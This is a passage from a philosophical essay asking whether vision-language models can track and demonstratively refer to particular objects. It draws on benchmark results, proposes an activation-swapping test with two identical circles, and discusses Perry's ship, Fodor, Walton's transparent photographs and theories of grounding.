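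In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 models on videos in which someone pours a liquid, spreads out coins, moves straws or reshapes playdough. The model has to judge whether the quantity stays the same. It does in half of the videos, and each of these has a matching video in which the quantity changes. The models' accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, where chance is 33%. Six people averaged 98%.

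Most models leaned towards answering "the same". With blank images, models gave this answer on 86% of the questions where it was correct, compared with about 60% with the real frames. Only three models, all from 2025, got both videos in a pair right more than a third of the time. Luo and colleagues also treat a third as the chance rate for pairs, but someone guessing independently among three options would get both right one time in nine. Even by that lower standard, 82 of the 112 models did no better than guessing.

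Luo and colleagues also examined attention weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model attended more to the first frame when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly reported a change. This is consistent with a model that keeps its record of the starting scene and doesn't update it, but the evidence comes from one model, and the attention weights were only observed, not altered to test their effect. The tests also concern amounts, so a model could follow a glass through the whole video and still misjudge the water in it.

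### Two identical circles exchange places

A better test would use two identical red circles, side by side. A white ring surrounds the left one in the first frame and then disappears. In an exchange video, the circles move around their common centre until they have swapped places. In a return video, they go a quarter of the way round and come back. The researcher then asks which side the circle that had the ring is on now.

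Because the circles are identical, both kinds of video end with the same frame. Five frames are enough to tell the two kinds apart. Each circle moves 45 degrees between frames, so it is closer to its own last position than to the other circle's, which is 135 degrees away. With three frames, each circle would move 90 degrees and be equally far from both positions, so even a person couldn't tell whether the circles had exchanged places.

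The circles should move clockwise in half of the videos and anticlockwise in the other half. The table shows which way a line between the circles slopes.

| Video | Second frame | Third frame | Fourth frame | Ringed circle ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, clockwise | Down to the right | Upright | Up to the right | Right |
| Return, clockwise first | Down to the right | Upright | Down to the right | Left |
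| Exchange, anticlockwise | Up to the right | Upright | Down to the right | Right |
| Return, anticlockwise first | Up to the right | Upright | Up to the right | Left |

No single frame is enough to determine the answer, since each slope occurs once with "left" and once with "right". The researcher would also put the ring on the right-hand circle in half of the videos, which reverses the answers.

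A model that remembers only the ring's position would get every return video right and every exchange video wrong. A model that guesses would get half of each kind right. Both models would score 50% overall, so the researcher has to report scores for the two kinds of video separately. A model that follows the circle would do well on both kinds.

Correct answers alone wouldn't establish that the model has a state for the circle, because it could write out where the circle is in each frame and use those notes. So the researcher should ask for a one-word answer and then examine the last frame. Any difference between the vectors for the right circle in the two kinds of video must come from earlier frames, since the last frames match in every pixel. The researcher averages this difference over many videos:

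T = average vector when the right circle had the ring − average vector when it didn't

She then subtracts T from the ringed circle's tokens in new videos and adds it to the other circle's tokens. If the model now answers with the other circle's side, T marks the circle that had the ring. To rule out that T just encodes the right-hand side, she should estimate it from circles on the right and test it with the ringed circle on the left. Random vectors of the same length would serve as a control. If the swap doesn't change the answer, the result is less informative, because the model might store the information at other tokens.

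Nothing in the last frame shows which circle had the ring, so the model can correctly apply the description "the one that had the ring" only by having followed the circle. Someone might object that T only means this description, but the description itself depends on the tracking, as in Evans's case of the spilled pills.

T could also be a general label for targets, which may be all that people have when they track several identical shapes. To test for separate states, the researcher could put a white ring around one circle and a black ring around the other, then ask about either one.

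### Two ends of one ship

In an example from John Perry, a large ship is passing behind a block of buildings. A man points to the bow on one side and the stern on the other, and doubts that *that* ship is the same as *that* one. There is only one ship, so he seems to doubt that a thing is identical with itself, which nobody could doubt. Stojnić and Lepore (2020), in *Fodor and demonstratives in LOT*, raise this puzzle for the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that people think in a mental language.

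Fodor answered by numbering the mental demonstratives. The man's thought contains THAT₁ and THAT₂, two mental symbols for one ship, so he can wonder whether they refer to the same thing. Stojnić and Lepore object that this gives "that" endlessly many meanings, and that something must determine which number each thought gets. The ship can't, because both symbols refer to it.

Position IDs could do this in a model, with one ID for the bow's position and another for the stern's. The word "that" could keep a single meaning even though the ID vectors differed. But the IDs would then be more like ways of presenting the ship than like the ship itself, which again suggests that they belong to the sense.

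On the object reading, a model that recognises a partly hidden ship as a single object should also have something in common in its internal states at the two visible ends. Paperno's case study doesn't cover partly hidden objects, and Luo and colleagues leave them for future work. A test could use two videos with the same first and last frames. In one, the bow and stern move forward together. In the other, the bow moves first and the stern follows later, as if they belonged to two ships. The researcher tells the model that the ship on the right is called *Enterprise* and asks for the name of the ship on the left. The model should answer "*Enterprise*" for the first video and say that it can't tell for the second. The researcher then copies the states at both ends from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "*Enterprise*", those states carry the information that the two ends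 belong together.

A model could fail this test and still be able to refer to the ship, since the man in Perry's example refers to it twice without realising that there is only one ship.

### Available for reasoning

Evans required information about an object to feed into a system that reasons. The best evidence on what language models can reason with comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It identifies internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues estimate how a small change in the running vector h affects the final vector at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J, and they read off the words with

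softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where W converts a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are those that h generally disposes the model to produce.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the results. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared among these states. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore used the replacement for flexible reasoning but not for routine prediction.

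A position ID might be useful only for one routine, such as retrieving a colour. To test this, researchers could swap the IDs of a chipped mug and an intact one, or swap T if the circle experiment finds it. They could then ask what colour a particular mug is, whether it is the larger one, whether the user should throw it away, and what might happen to someone who drinks from it. If only the colour answers change, the model uses the state only for that routine. If all the answers change, the researchers could suppress the reportable states and test whether the swap still affects the harder answers.

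The method of Gurnee and colleagues mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token in the vocabulary. It might find "mug", "chipped" and "left", but there is no token for this particular mug, and those three words together make a description. So the workspace result shows that models have states of the right kind for reasoning, but not that any of these states stands for an individual object.

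Chalmers adds that a set of active concepts does not amount to a thought. A model in which "mug" and "chipped" are active might be representing that the mug is chipped, that it isn't, or that it would be if someone dropped it. He proposes a "thought log", which would list a system's judgements and goals as whole propositions. As a step towards this, he cites research that uses probes to identify names and countries in a model's activations, and the model's binding vectors to determine who lives where.

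A log entry for the kitchen could be "the mug on the left is chipped" or "that mug is chipped". Chalmers thinks a description is usually enough, even if the content of a thought really depends on the thinker's surroundings. He is probably right about a still photograph, because we would predict the same answers from either entry. But if the mugs swap places and the model then warns the user about the mug on the right, we would have predicted the wrong warning from an entry that identifies the mug by its original place.

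### The function of tracking

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state refers to an object only if it has the function of carrying information about the object and the system uses that information. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a state can correlate with an object by accident. Links to stored facts or sensory images aren't enough either, they argue, because these only connect one representation with another. A state can get its function from evolution or learning, and having a function makes it possible for the state to be wrong. For example, a cell in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

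They argue that some language models meet both conditions, particularly those further trained on people's ratings of their answers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks in reply whether such models might be just as successful without referential grounding. If so, their success would not be evidence of such grounding.

Whether tracking an object with a position ID amounts to referring to it depends on what training rewarded. A model trained only on still images is never penalized for treating "the mug" as "whatever is on the left". Training rewards following an object only when objects move and the correct answer depends on which object is which.

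Researchers could therefore train two copies of a small model on the same videos, in which identical objects swap places. The first copy would be trained to answer questions about a particular object, and the second to answer questions only about places. If a state like T develops only in the first copy, and removing it harms performance only on questions about particular objects, then the state is there because it helped the model follow objects. This would also partly answer the sceptical question, since it compares a model that has the state with one that doesn't.

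A model's internal state could have the function of following whichever object it currently marks, as a radar follows whichever aircraft the operator selects. Training could not give a state the function of tracking one particular user's mug, because the model had never encountered that mug. Causation therefore has to determine which object the state currently marks.

### Seeing a mug through a photograph

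If the model has only a photograph, it's unclear whether it could perceive the mug or only the picture. In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), Kendall Walton argued that people literally see things through photographs, as they do through mirrors and telescopes. If the mug had not been chipped, the photograph would have shown no chip, whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painter who hadn't noticed the chip would have left it out.

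Walton needed a further condition, because a machine could print a description of a scene without relying on anyone's beliefs. He noticed that someone looking at a photograph might confuse a house with a barn, as they might in life, while someone reading a description is more likely to confuse the word "house" with "hearse". By this test, a model that receives pixels and tends to confuse things that look alike is closer to seeing the mug than a model that receives only a caption.

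Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll objected that when we see a thing, we can normally tell where it is relative to our bodies, but a photograph of it doesn't give us this information. Walton replied that someone can see a flower through an arrangement of mirrors without being able to tell where it is. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin then proposed that seeing requires a process that carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer, whether or not she can use it. Mirrors carry this information, but photographs don't.

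A position ID marks a place in the picture, not a direction from the camera or the user. So on the critics' view, a model given a photograph doesn't see the mug, even if it passes every test a photograph allows. The same applies to a recorded video, although it adds movement. A robot with a live camera could meet the condition, because turning the camera would change the mug's direction from the camera and the image would change with it.

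Coelho Mollo and Millière put less weight on direct contact. They imagine implants that record everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would have no more direct access to the world than a language model, but its data would contain far more information about the world. They place text, captioned images and these recordings on a continuum. If they are right, a photograph could support reference to the mug even if nobody perceives the mug through it.

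### If a model passed every test

Suppose a model with a live camera follows the chipped mug when someone moves it, distinguishes it from a matching mug, treats the parts visible on either side of a teapot as one mug, and reasons about it. Suppose also that it does all this using an internal state that training shaped for that purpose.

Campbell and Smithies would still deny that the model has a demonstrative thought about the mug unless it also has experiences. None of the tests measures experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Dehaene and colleagues hold that being conscious of information just is having it in a global workspace. On their theory, success in the reasoning test would count in favour of the model being conscious, although they urge caution because the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, among other differences. Smithies would answer that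 the super-blindsighter has no experience of the mug, even though his information about it is just as available for reasoning.

Those who think an unconscious link is enough would conclude that the state refers to the mug. Burge would also require the state to stay accurate when the light and viewing angle change. If swapping the state with the state for the mug's twin changes which mug the model calls "that mug", the words plausibly take their referent from the state. A model that passed the same tests on a recorded video would be a harder case, and whether its state refers to the mug would depend on whether the link has to be current.

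On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, and on Koch's, the test results would not affect whether a model's names refer. A model that failed every test could still use "Peano" to refer to Peano. Passing would help when the model is the first to mention a mug, and so has no earlier use from which to borrow reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still require an intention, though it could be implicit. If a model had an internal state that tracked one mug, was used in its reasoning and determined when it wrote "that mug", the state would come close to the kind of concept they have in mind, and they would have to explain what it lacks.
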